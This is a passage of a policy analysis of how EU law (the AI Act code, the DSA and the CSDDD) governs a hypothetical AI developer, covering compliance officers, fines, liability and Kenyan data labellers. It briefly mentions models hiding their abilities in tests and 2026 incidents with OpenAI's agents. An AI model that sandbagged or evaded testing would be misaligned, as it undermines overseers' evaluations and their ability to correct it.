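METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for a fictional developer. It follows the Code, with sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Real companies have made their own arrangements.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This is close to the Code's pattern, and the group's role is advisory, like that of the DSA's head of compliance.

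Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer", who oversees its safety policy. In October 2024, nine months before the Code came out, it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, who was already its chief science officer. A good argument for combining the roles is that a senior scientist understands the models and other executives will listen. But if the person who monitors risk also directs research, the company falls outside the Code's standard pattern and can't rely on it to show compliance. The company then has to show that it has still divided responsibilities clearly and in a way that suits its structure.

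Outsiders can read these frameworks but can't easily see how often the leaders reject the advice. The Code may help, because signatories must keep records of their key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request.

### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

Staff who can't persuade their managers can go to the regulator. The AI Office opened a reporting channel in late November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it in any official EU language and can stay anonymous. The channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says suppliers can use it too.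 The Commission's separate complaint tool for the general public covers only AI systems.

The channel could be very useful for incidents during testing. Outside researchers discovered two of the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and an employee might have known about similar incidents much earlier.

Protection for whistleblowers is the weak point. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), the EU's whistleblower directive would start to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which are hard to enforce against an employer in the United States. A Pellworth engineer in San Francisco could report a breach to Brussels but, if dismissed for it, would probably have to rely on American law. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff, but it does not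 cover Pellworth because the company's model is below the law's compute threshold.

### Whether an independent function changes decisions

There seems to be no study of whether compliance functions have changed decisions at AI developers or large platforms. The best evidence comes from banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2011) called lack of oversight one of the most significant weaknesses in the financial crisis. This is a regulator's judgement, but researchers have also measured the effect.

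In 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. In 2012, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. According to the 2024 audit, X's compliance officer reported to the chief executive.

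These studies can't prove that independence was the cause, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers. More importantly, a bad loan costs the bank that made it, so its risk officer can appeal to the bank's own interest. If Pellworth's model helped someone make a virus, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so an independent officer there would have a harder argument to win than one at a bank.

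A fixed limit would help the officer, because "This model is above the limit we gave the AI Office" is much harder for a chief executive to dismiss than "I think this feature is harmful". The Code requires such limits but the DSA does not, so the same officer might have more influence over a model release than over a new chatbot feature.

Auditors could test the claim more directly than they have so far. Albert notes that the first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. The auditors did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one. Suppose Pellworth's compliance function reviewed 50 new features in a year and objected to 10, and the company changed 6 of the 10 and launched the other 4 as planned. Those figures would be more informative than a positive opinion on Article 41, though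 they would still leave out features that engineers dropped because they expected an objection.

### Whether it shields directors

Critics suspect that compliance departments mainly protect the people at the top. If something goes wrong, directors can point to a qualified officer, a long policy and a clean audit.

The DSA makes the management body itself accountable for how the company organises compliance. Courts have also held individuals responsible. In 2013, a Munich court ordered a former Siemens finance chief to pay the company €15 million for failing to ensure an effective system against bribery. Siemens had a compliance organisation at the time, but it did not work well enough. The two sides later settled for much less.

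American law is more lenient toward directors. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, directors are liable for poor oversight only in extreme cases, such as making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignoring its warnings. Having a compliance function largely rebuts the first charge, but it can make the second easier to prove, because a written warning shows what the directors knew.

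So the compliance function protects directors who heed its warnings, and can expose those who don't, provided that someone keeps a record. This makes FTI's modest request for full minutes important. If Pellworth's head of compliance gave warnings only in conversation, the directors could later deny hearing them.

### One function for all three laws

None of the three laws prevents Pellworth from putting everything under one head of risk. An officer who is independent of operations, as the DSA requires, could also serve as the chief risk officer in the Code's standard pattern. A joint team could keep one record of incidents and give the board one account of, say, the danger to hospitals, instead of three overlapping ones.

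The laws may place responsibility on different boards. The DSA's duties fall on the company that provides the service, which for X is a subsidiary in Dublin. The Code's duties fall on the developer that signed it, and the CSDDD can cover the parent of a whole group if the group meets its thresholds. This would be simple for Pellworth, which has no EU subsidiary. But in a group structured like X's, the directors in Dublin might approve a risk strategy for software that engineers in California design and control.

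A joint team would also need to understand model testing, elections and labour conditions. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities in a test may know nothing about elections or about wages in Kenya. If the budget paid for too few staff, a single manager would probably neglect the labellers first, because the Commission can already enforce the AI Act, while the CSDDD's duties begin in 2029 and concern people far from head office. The board might never learn of that choice.

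Disagreement between specialists is also useful to the directors. The specialist in model testing might consider a release safe, while the human rights specialist thinks the remaining harm to patients is too great. If both report to one manager who settles the matter, the directors see only the result. Pellworth could avoid this by keeping a separate lead for each law who can take objections straight to the board. The leads could still share records and support staff.

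## Fines by regulators and claims by victims

Regulators can fine Pellworth for breaching any of the three laws, whether or not the breach has hurt anyone. Victims can sometimes sue as well, but Omnibus I leaves most of the rules on suing under the CSDDD to national law.

### Maximum fines

A company that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of turnover under the DSA and 3% under the CSDDD.

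Suppose Pellworth has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €2 billion from the EU, and a smaller lab has a turnover of €300 million.

| | AI Act, model rules | DSA | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | 6% | 3% |
| **Pellworth, €20 billion** | €600 million | €1.2 billion | €600 million |
| **Smaller lab, €300 million** | €15 million | €18 million | None, because the lab is too small for the directive |

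For the smaller lab, 3% of turnover would be €9 million, so the AI Act's fixed sum of €15 million applies, which is 5% of its turnover. The fixed sum is higher than 3% of turnover for every model provider with a turnover below €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). Without it, the fifty-person start-up could release a dangerous model and risk only a very small fine.

A higher maximum applies to practices that the AI Act bans outright. It is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which for Pellworth would be €1.4 billion. Under the DSA, the Commission can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for Pellworth, for each day it fails to obey certain orders.

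According to Clifford Chance, the 2024 text of the CSDDD required each country to set its maximum fine at 5% or more, whereas Omnibus I fixes it at 3% everywhere. That is a cut of at least 40%, as the certification group Preferred by Nature notes in *Breakdown* (2025). In Recital 48 of Omnibus I, the European Union justifies the uniform limit as a way to ensure a level playing field. This aim is sensible, since Pellworth could change its supervisor by opening a branch outside Germany, but a uniform limit of 5% would also have achieved it.

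Omnibus I also rules out some CSDDD fines. An authority can't punish a company for leaving a less significant harm until later if the company has set its priorities properly, or for a harm it missed despite doing everything the directive requires.

### Two fines for the same conduct

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice applies this rule to heavy administrative fines as well as criminal sentences, but allows exceptions.

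The Belgian postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its system of discounts in 2011, and the competition authority fined it €37.4 million over the same system in 2012. A Belgian court annulled the first fine in 2016. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a second case about the same facts is allowed on certain conditions. The two laws must have different legitimate aims, and clear rules must make it predictable that a company could face both cases. The authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty must fit the seriousness of the offence.

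Suppose Pellworth releases a model without testing it properly, and the chatbot then helps criminals break into hospitals. The Commission could fine Pellworth under the AI Act for failing to evaluate the model, and under the DSA for failing to assess the search service. These are probably separate failures, so the rule would not apply. If a court thought they were the same, the Commission would have to meet the conditions in *bpost*. It could easily coordinate the two cases because it enforces both laws. Coordinating with the German CSDDD supervisor would take more effort.

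The three maximum fines for Pellworth add up to €2.4 billion, or 12% of its turnover. A total close to that for a single mistake would be hard to defend as proportionate. The rule doesn't limit what victims can claim, because compensation is not a punishment.

### What Omnibus I left of Article 29

The original Article 29 of the CSDDD would have given victims throughout the EU a common basis for suing. Omnibus I deleted that basis but kept several rules on how such cases should work.

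| | 2024 text | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| **When a company is liable** | It intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm, and this caused damage | National law decides |
| **Damage caused only by a business partner** | The company is not liable | National law decides |
| **Claims by unions and campaign groups on victims' behalf** | Countries must allow them on reasonable conditions | National law decides |
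| **Harm outside the EU** | The national law implementing the directive applies | The ordinary rules apply, unless a country gives its own law priority |
| **Amount** | Full compensation, with no punitive damages | The same, once a company is liable under national law |
| **Time limit** | At least five years | The same |
| **Costs and evidence** | Costs must not be prohibitive; courts can order companies to disclose evidence | The same |

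The directive guarantees full compensation to victims who win their claims, but it no longer requires countries to provide a legal basis for those claims. Under Recital 49 of Omnibus I, countries must still ensure effective access to justice, and a court might use this against a country that blocked every claim. That would be hard to argue, since lawmakers deliberately removed the basis for liability.

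Under Germany's 2021 law, as originally passed, a breach of its due diligence duties does not create civil liability. If Germany keeps this rule, the labellers in Nairobi could not sue Pellworth for breaking the German law that implements the CSDDD. They could still rely on other law, but this would normally be Kenyan law, because the EU's Rome II Regulation generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. They would also have to persuade a German court to hear a case between Kenyan workers and an American company.

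Griffin and Fornasari thought Article 29 was weak even before the cuts. Victims would have had to prove that proper due diligence would have prevented the harm, which is very hard when the company decides how to carry out that due diligence. The company could also use any uncertainty to prolong the case and raise the victims' costs.

### The first damages under French law

The best evidence of how these suits turn out comes from France's 2017 duty of vigilance law, which requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm at their subsidiaries and suppliers. Global Rights Compliance's *Eight years of the Duty of Vigilance Law* counts 30 public formal notices (the usual step before a suit) and 13 lawsuits between 2017 and 2024. In the first judgment on a plan's content, in December 2023, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan.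 An appeal court upheld the order in 2025.

No victim received damages under the law until 12 March 2026, when the Paris Judicial Court ruled against the parent company of the cosmetics group Yves Rocher. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, describes how 157 of the 379 workers at the group's Turkish subsidiary joined a trade union in early 2018. The subsidiary began dismissing staff that May, starting with 132 people, many of whom had taken part in the union campaign.

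The company argued that Turkish law should apply. The court disagreed, treating the French law as an "overriding mandatory provision", a rule so important to a country that its courts apply it even when foreign law would normally govern the case. Omnibus I removed the requirement for other countries to give their due diligence laws the same status, but still lets them do so.

The court then examined the company's plans for 2017 and 2018, which covered risks at suppliers but left out subsidiaries. The company said it had chosen to begin with the businesses it controlled least. The court accepted that companies may set priorities, but not that they may leave out a whole category without assessing it.

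The hardest question was whether the poor plans had caused the dismissals. Managers in Turkey had decided on the dismissals, and the parent company argued that a better plan would at most have improved the chances of preventing them. But auditors had already warned in 2012, before the parent bought the subsidiary, that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. After the dismissals, the parent ordered another audit, changed local management and negotiated a settlement. The court concluded that the parent had known enough to foresee the danger and had the power to act, so a proper plan could have prevented the harm.

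Bright and colleagues report that legal scholars have criticised the court for coming close to presuming that any risk missing from a plan was avoidable, and for using the company's later repairs as evidence that it could have acted earlier. The second criticism is more worrying, because a company might hesitate to help victims if its help could be used as evidence against it. Still, the judgment makes Griffin and Fornasari's prediction about proof look too pessimistic, at least where a company ignored a specific warning about its own subsidiary.

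### How little the workers received

The sums awarded support the pessimists' view much better. Of the 81 former employees who sued, 72 had already accepted a settlement in 2019, and the court rejected their claims. Six of the other nine received €8,000 each. The union received €40,000, and two campaign groups received a symbolic euro each.

According to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), 80 workers had asked for €70,000 each, or €5.6 million in total. They received €48,000 between them, less than 1% of that, almost eight years after the first dismissals. World March of Women (2026), a feminist network, blames the low award on the burden of proof, which the court placed largely on the claimants. The court also found too little evidence for claims of damage to health and discrimination against women. But the total was low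 partly because of the earlier settlement, which public pressure may have helped to produce.

### What a court can order a company to do

On 25 June 2026, the same court decided a case that campaign groups and local authorities had brought against the oil company TotalEnergies in January 2020. Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026) explains that the parties spent years arguing over which court should hear the case and who was entitled to sue.

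The court found TotalEnergies' plan incomplete because it omitted the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. It gave the company six months to add them but set no penalty for delay. It refused to order cuts in production because the company must choose its own measures, at least at first. A further hearing in January 2027 may show how closely the court is willing to examine those measures. TotalEnergies has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

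Lawyers may try to use this ruling against AI companies, since it treats harm from customers' normal use of a product as the seller's concern. The analogy is imperfect because burning oil always produces emissions, whereas a model harms people only when it fails or someone misuses it. The CSDDD also leaves most customers outside the chain of activities, though France's current law may reach further. Even if such a suit succeeded, the court would probably order Pellworth to describe the danger and propose measures, rather than to withdraw the model.

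### Claims under the DSA and the AI Act

Article 54 of the DSA lets users of a service seek compensation for damage they suffer because the provider breached the DSA. It applies only to users, so a hospital patient could not rely on it if someone else used a chatbot to harm them.

Users have difficulty showing a breach of Articles 34 and 35, which are generally thought too vague to enforce in court. They can more easily rely on the DSA's more precise duties. In October 2025, for example, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let users keep a feed that does not rely on profiling, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

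Victims may be able to get round the problem by relying on a Commission decision. Article 54 does not exclude any of the DSA's duties from compensation claims, and Article 82 bars national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter. After the Commission fined AliExpress over its handling of illegal products, for example, a buyer whose child was hurt by a dangerous toy could argue that the breach was already established. The buyer would still have to prove that this breach caused the injury, and no court appears to have settled whether such a claim can succeed.

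The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. Article 85 (in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*) lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, and the authority must take the complaint into account. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a separate channel for companies to complain about the models they build products on.

### The new rules on defective products

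In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law for people harmed by AI, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

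The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

The directive also eases the burden of proof in scientifically or technically complex cases (EU Reporter, 2024). A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. If the AI Act's duties for models count as such rules, an AI Office finding against Pellworth could help an injured person win in court.

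The directive limits who can claim and for what. Article 5, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, gives the right to "any natural person", so a company could not claim for damage that an escaped model did to its systems. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a woman unfairly marked down by a hiring tool, though the withdrawn directive might have.

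The courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives bad advice is a defective product. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still does not treat information as a product. If Pellworth's chatbot gave a parent the wrong dose of paracetamol, Pellworth would compare the answer to the newspaper column. The parent would reply that the software had malfunctioned by producing the answer. The parent seems to have the better argument, because the newspaper only carried advice that a person had written.

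The directive handles misuse better than the CSDDD does. A manufacturer remains liable if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A patient injured in a cyberattack could therefore argue that Pellworth's model was defective because it lacked normal safeguards, even though a criminal carried out the attack.

### Damages beyond a company's assets

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation and concluded that liability works badly when the company can't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. A catastrophe caused by AI could involve both problems.

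Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that Pellworth's model causes a pandemic that kills a million people, and that courts would award €1 million for each death. The damages would be €1 trillion. If everything Pellworth owns is worth €100 billion, it can pay only a tenth of that:

expected harm per year = 0.0001 × €1 trillion = €100 million

expected payment per year = 0.0001 × €100 billion = €10 million

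A safeguard that removed the risk for €50 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but it would cost Pellworth more than the damages the company could expect to pay. A start-up with €50 million in assets could expect to pay just €5,000 a year in damages.

A fine can help because the AI Office can punish Pellworth for lacking the safeguard without waiting for the pandemic. Taking expected damages into account, a maximum fine of €600 million would make the safeguard worth buying if the yearly chance of being fined exceeded about 7% (€40 million ÷ €600 million). For the start-up, whose maximum fine is €15 million, even paying the maximum every year would cost less than the safeguard. The power to restrict or withdraw a model therefore matters more than the fine for small developers.

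Compulsory insurance and punitive damages could make liability stronger. Many European nuclear operators must have insurance or other financial cover for at least €700 million, but none of the three laws requires AI developers to insure themselves. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for accidents that nearly became catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the risk while they still could. Article 29 of the CSDDD rules out such damages for due diligence claims, because compensation may not exceed the actual damage.

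### Proving that the model made the difference

Pellworth's own tests could become evidence. In its first test, 65% of the people who used the model broke into the copy of a hospital's network, compared with 20% of those who did not. If a real attacker used the model and succeeded, and the model never makes an attack less likely to work, the chance that the attack would otherwise have failed is:

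(65 − 20) ÷ 65 ≈ 69%

After Pellworth added safeguards, the success rate with the model fell to 30%, and the same calculation gives a 33% chance that the model made the difference. A court that asked only whether this was more likely than not might hold Pellworth liable for harm done before the safeguards were added but not after. French and German judges generally want more certainty than that, and tests on 20 people would leave considerable doubt.

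A claim over a pandemic would be harder still to prove. The attacker might have used several models, a textbook and a skilled friend, and the best evidence might be one conversation on Pellworth's servers. A court can order the company to disclose only the records it still has. The reasoning in the Yves Rocher case could help victims if Pellworth had known of the danger and had the means to reduce it, though a court would have to extend that reasoning considerably to cover a stranger's crime.

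### Staff at the AI Office

If victims can't easily sue over a catastrophe, much depends on whether regulators can find the problem first. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, put the whole Office at more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The counts of 36 and over 40 may differ in date or in whom they include.

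Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two in 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

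The posts may be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted some strong researchers but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed the adviser.

The Office has already sent questions to more than 30 model providers, so its evaluation unit has only about one person for each. A single case against a large developer could occupy several of these staff for years, and the possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first. Because the Office has so few staff, a 7% yearly chance of a maximum fine seems too high for a breach that the company hides well.

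For rare disasters, the EU would therefore gain more from hiring evaluators than from restoring the deleted part of Article 29. But restoring it would help the labellers in Nairobi more than hiring evaluators would. They are identifiable and know what has happened to them, and Pellworth could easily afford to compensate them, but the AI Office has no duty to look at their working conditions.

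## Workers who label data and moderate content

Data labelling, which Pellworth buys from its contractor in Nairobi, also includes tasks such as outlining every pedestrian in a street scene for a self-driving car. A content moderator looks at posts that users or software have flagged and decides whether they break a service's rules. The same outsourcing firms often do both, and companies use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters.

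Much of this work is dull, and some of it is horrible. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, told AFP (2025) that workers had to zoom in on photographs of dead people and outline their wounds to train an AI to write autopsy reports. The CSDDD requires companies that buy this work to address such conditions, which the AI Act and the DSA hardly mention.

### From the developer to the worker

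An AI developer or platform usually contracts with an outsourcing firm, which hires the workers and promises a certain volume and accuracy. That firm may hire another firm. Sama, a labelling company whose clients have included Meta and Microsoft, had over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda when Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford, assessed it. A company in India supplied another 1% of its workforce. Other labellers have no employer and compete for tasks on online platforms.

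IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that this arrangement lets technology companies shift responsibility to contractors in countries with weak enforcement.

### Pay and contracts

Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers. Sama took part but refused to give the researchers access to its sites or allow a company-wide survey, so they found interviewees through unions, other researchers and social media. Researchers can identify problems from interviews like these but can't tell how common they are.

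Sama paid more than the legal minimum, and paid on time. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238. Sama said it based this figure on a standard method for calculating a living wage, but it had left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. It gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years. Workers described being "benched" between contracts, waiting without pay for a renewal that might never come. Sama's policy is to respect the right to join a union, but it had not recognised any independent workers' body.

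Fairwork's scores for Sama suggest that customers take a risk when they rely on suppliers' promises. In 2023 Sama scored 0 out of 10, then 5 after it promised 24 changes. Two years later, Fairwork could not confirm seven of those changes. Sama made or promised 22 more during the new assessment, such as paying staff for compulsory meetings, but its final score was only 3.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers. In the previous month, the women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer and the men about 26,100, not adjusted for hours. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs. The respondents were volunteers, and they answered while more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi were losing their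 jobs, which probably made them gloomier about the future. But the results are consistent with Fairwork's conclusion that legal pay can be too little to live on.

In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), several workers said that software scored their speed, errors and idle time, and that the scores affected bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray had to decide quickly on ambiguous posts about the war there, and lost bonuses when his decisions differed from the system's.

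### Psychological harm

The most detailed medical evidence comes from a lawsuit. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. Of those evaluated, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms lasting at least a year after they left the job. Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause.

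According to the medical reports, moderators at first had 70 seconds to review each item and later had 50. At 50 seconds each, a moderator reviews about 500 items in seven hours.

People who are ill are more likely to sue, so the 81% figure can't be applied to moderators in general. Still, this selection effect alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate. If 140 people were evaluated, about 113 had severe PTSD. Even if the Nairobi centre had employed 300 moderators and all the others were healthy, those 113 would be more than a third of the staff.

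A 2024 survey by the psychologist Ruth Spence and colleagues also found that moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more distress, and that supportive colleagues weakened the link. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the labour rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites 60 incidents of psychological harm that Equidem recorded among 76 workers. One worker can report several incidents, so fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed.

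The evidence of trauma is much stronger for moderators than for labellers. A labeller who outlines pedestrians in images all day may be exhausted and underpaid, but is unlikely to develop PTSD from the work. A due diligence team should therefore start by identifying which workers see violent or sexual material.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and poor mental health support. More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023, as Sama was closing its moderation centre. They said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Sama said it was leaving moderation for economic reasons, according to DW's *Kenya*.

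Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Nothias describes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* how judges rejected this argument. In 2023 the labour court held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software, and issued interim orders that included psychiatric care. Mediation then failed, and the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

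In April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination about her affidavit, which the moderators say wrongly denies that Meta had a role in hiring and dismissing them (Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026)). The main hearing still had no date. More than four years after Motaung sued, there appears to be no judgment on the allegations.

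Thirty other former Sama workers sued in August 2026. Some had labelled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, and they say it included sexual material that nobody had warned them about. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that the 30 workers want the court to cancel their secrecy agreements and award each of them 100 million shillings. The reported total of 3.6 billion shillings would cover 36 people, not 30, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

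The companies deny wrongdoing. In the older case, Meta, Sama and Majorel say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health. As for the glasses, Meta told Nation (*Meta faces fresh storm as moderators complain over content from AI glasses*) that contractors sometimes review what users share with its AI, and that it filters this material to protect privacy. Sama said it knew of no workflow containing sexual content.

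Kenyan law may become less helpful to workers. In December 2024, President William Ruto announced that a new law would stop anyone from taking Sama to court again. A year later, Fairwork described the bill as still before parliament. In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, called for compensation for data workers and tighter rules for outsourcing firms (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

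### How much of the work AI now does

AI can already do much of the simplest labelling. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than online crowd workers on most tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Developers also use models to rate other models' answers.

Demand for data labelling seems to be moving towards specialist work. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. This shift helps doctors and programmers more than school-leavers in Nairobi. But nobody has a reliable count of labelling jobs worldwide, so it is unclear whether the total is falling.

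Recent mass redundancies are poor evidence either way. Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi in April 2026 and attributed them to Meta ending a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta might have replaced the workers with software, moved the work elsewhere or needed less of it.

Automation could also make the remaining jobs worse, so a company that halves its number of moderators does not necessarily halve the harm. If filters remove the obvious spam, moderators spend more of the day on posts that software can't judge, some of which will be violent.

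### Pellworth's labellers under the CSDDD

Suppose that in 2030 a woman in Nairobi works for Pellworth's contractor on a six-month contract. She earns 31,000 shillings a month labeling violent images to train the chatbot's safety filter. She has signed a secrecy agreement and goes unpaid between contracts.

Her work is very likely part of Pellworth's chain of activities, because labelling helps to develop the product. If she also reviewed conversations that users reported after the chatbot's launch, that work should count too. "Development" describes it less naturally, but the upstream part of the chain also includes business partners' activities related to the provision of a service.

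The next step is to find a right in the directive's annex that her conditions may breach:

| Listed right or prohibition | Problem in Nairobi | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Just and favourable conditions of work, including an adequate living wage** | Legal pay that does not cover a family's basic costs; unpaid compulsory tasks | Strong |
| **Safe and healthy working conditions** | Violent images without warnings, limits on exposure or proper counselling | Strong |
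| **Freedom of association and collective bargaining** | The contractor does not renew the contracts of workers who organise | Strong if workers can prove the reason |
| **Ban on forced labour** | Threats against workers who refuse sexual or violent material | Depends on the threats |
| **Ban on unequal treatment in employment** | Much lower pay than moderators get in richer countries | Weak |

The living wage matters most here because the annex requires more than the Kenyan minimum wage, so the contractor could obey Kenyan law and still cause an adverse impact.

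The argument that the moderators' pay is unequal is weak, even though the gap is large. According to Muthoni, moderators in the older Kenyan case say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. A court would probably not compare wages between countries with such different living costs, and the workers may have different employers. It would be easier to argue that $2.20 an hour is too little for Nairobi.

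International labour law defines forced labour as work that someone has not freely offered to do and does under threat of a penalty, so it is hard to prove from low pay and strict secrecy alone. A worker who learns only after signing that the job involves child abuse videos, and is then threatened for objecting, has a much better argument than one who objects only to the pay.

### What Pellworth may ask the contractor

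Omnibus I limits how Pellworth can investigate. Pellworth's first, broad search for harm relies on information that is reasonably available. In the in-depth stage, it may ask business partners for information only where necessary. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, Pellworth can ask only when it can't reasonably get the information another way.

The contractor in Nairobi has 900 workers, so it qualifies for this protection. Sama, which is much bigger, would also qualify. The limit is meant to spare small suppliers from too many questionnaires, but in this industry it also covers some fairly large firms.

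The effect may be better than it sounds, because Pellworth's other sources are often more reliable than a form that the contractor's managers fill in. They include Fairwork's assessments, court records, the Data Labelers Association and the workers themselves. Sama's improved score in 2023 depended partly on promises that Fairwork could not later confirm.

However, only the contractor has the full payroll and the records of how many hours each labeller spends on violent images. Pellworth should be able to request these, because a survey of 30 workers could not replace them. Its lawyers might instead use the limit as an excuse not to ask, and the German supervisor would then have to decide whether the information was reasonably available elsewhere.

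Secrecy agreements obstruct the alternatives. According to Odongo, some moderators could not tell their families or therapists what was making them ill. Pellworth could change this cheaply by stating in its contract that workers may discuss their conditions with doctors, unions, lawyers and due diligence assessors, while protecting users' data.

### What Pellworth must change

Once Pellworth finds the harm, it must take appropriate measures. It could require the contractor to warn applicants about disturbing material, limit daily exposure and provide independent counselling. It could also blur images or show them in black and white where the task allows. Article 10 also mentions changes to purchasing practices, which matter because the contractor can't raise wages for long if Pellworth keeps paying it the same price.

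Suppose a living wage is 10,000 shillings a month more than the labellers now earn. For 900 workers, the increase would cost:

900 × 10,000 × 12 = 108 million shillings a year, or about $840,000

That is less than 0.005% of Pellworth's worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Pellworth could hardly argue that a living wage was unaffordable, though it would have to make sure the money reached the workers.

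Labellers also need somewhere to complain. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers Association, says in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people could work a full month without pay and have nobody to report it to. Under the CSDDD, workers in the chain and their unions can complain directly to Pellworth, which must take reasonable steps to prevent retaliation. They can also send evidence to a supervisory authority. Whether they can claim compensation depends on national law.

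### The limits of leverage

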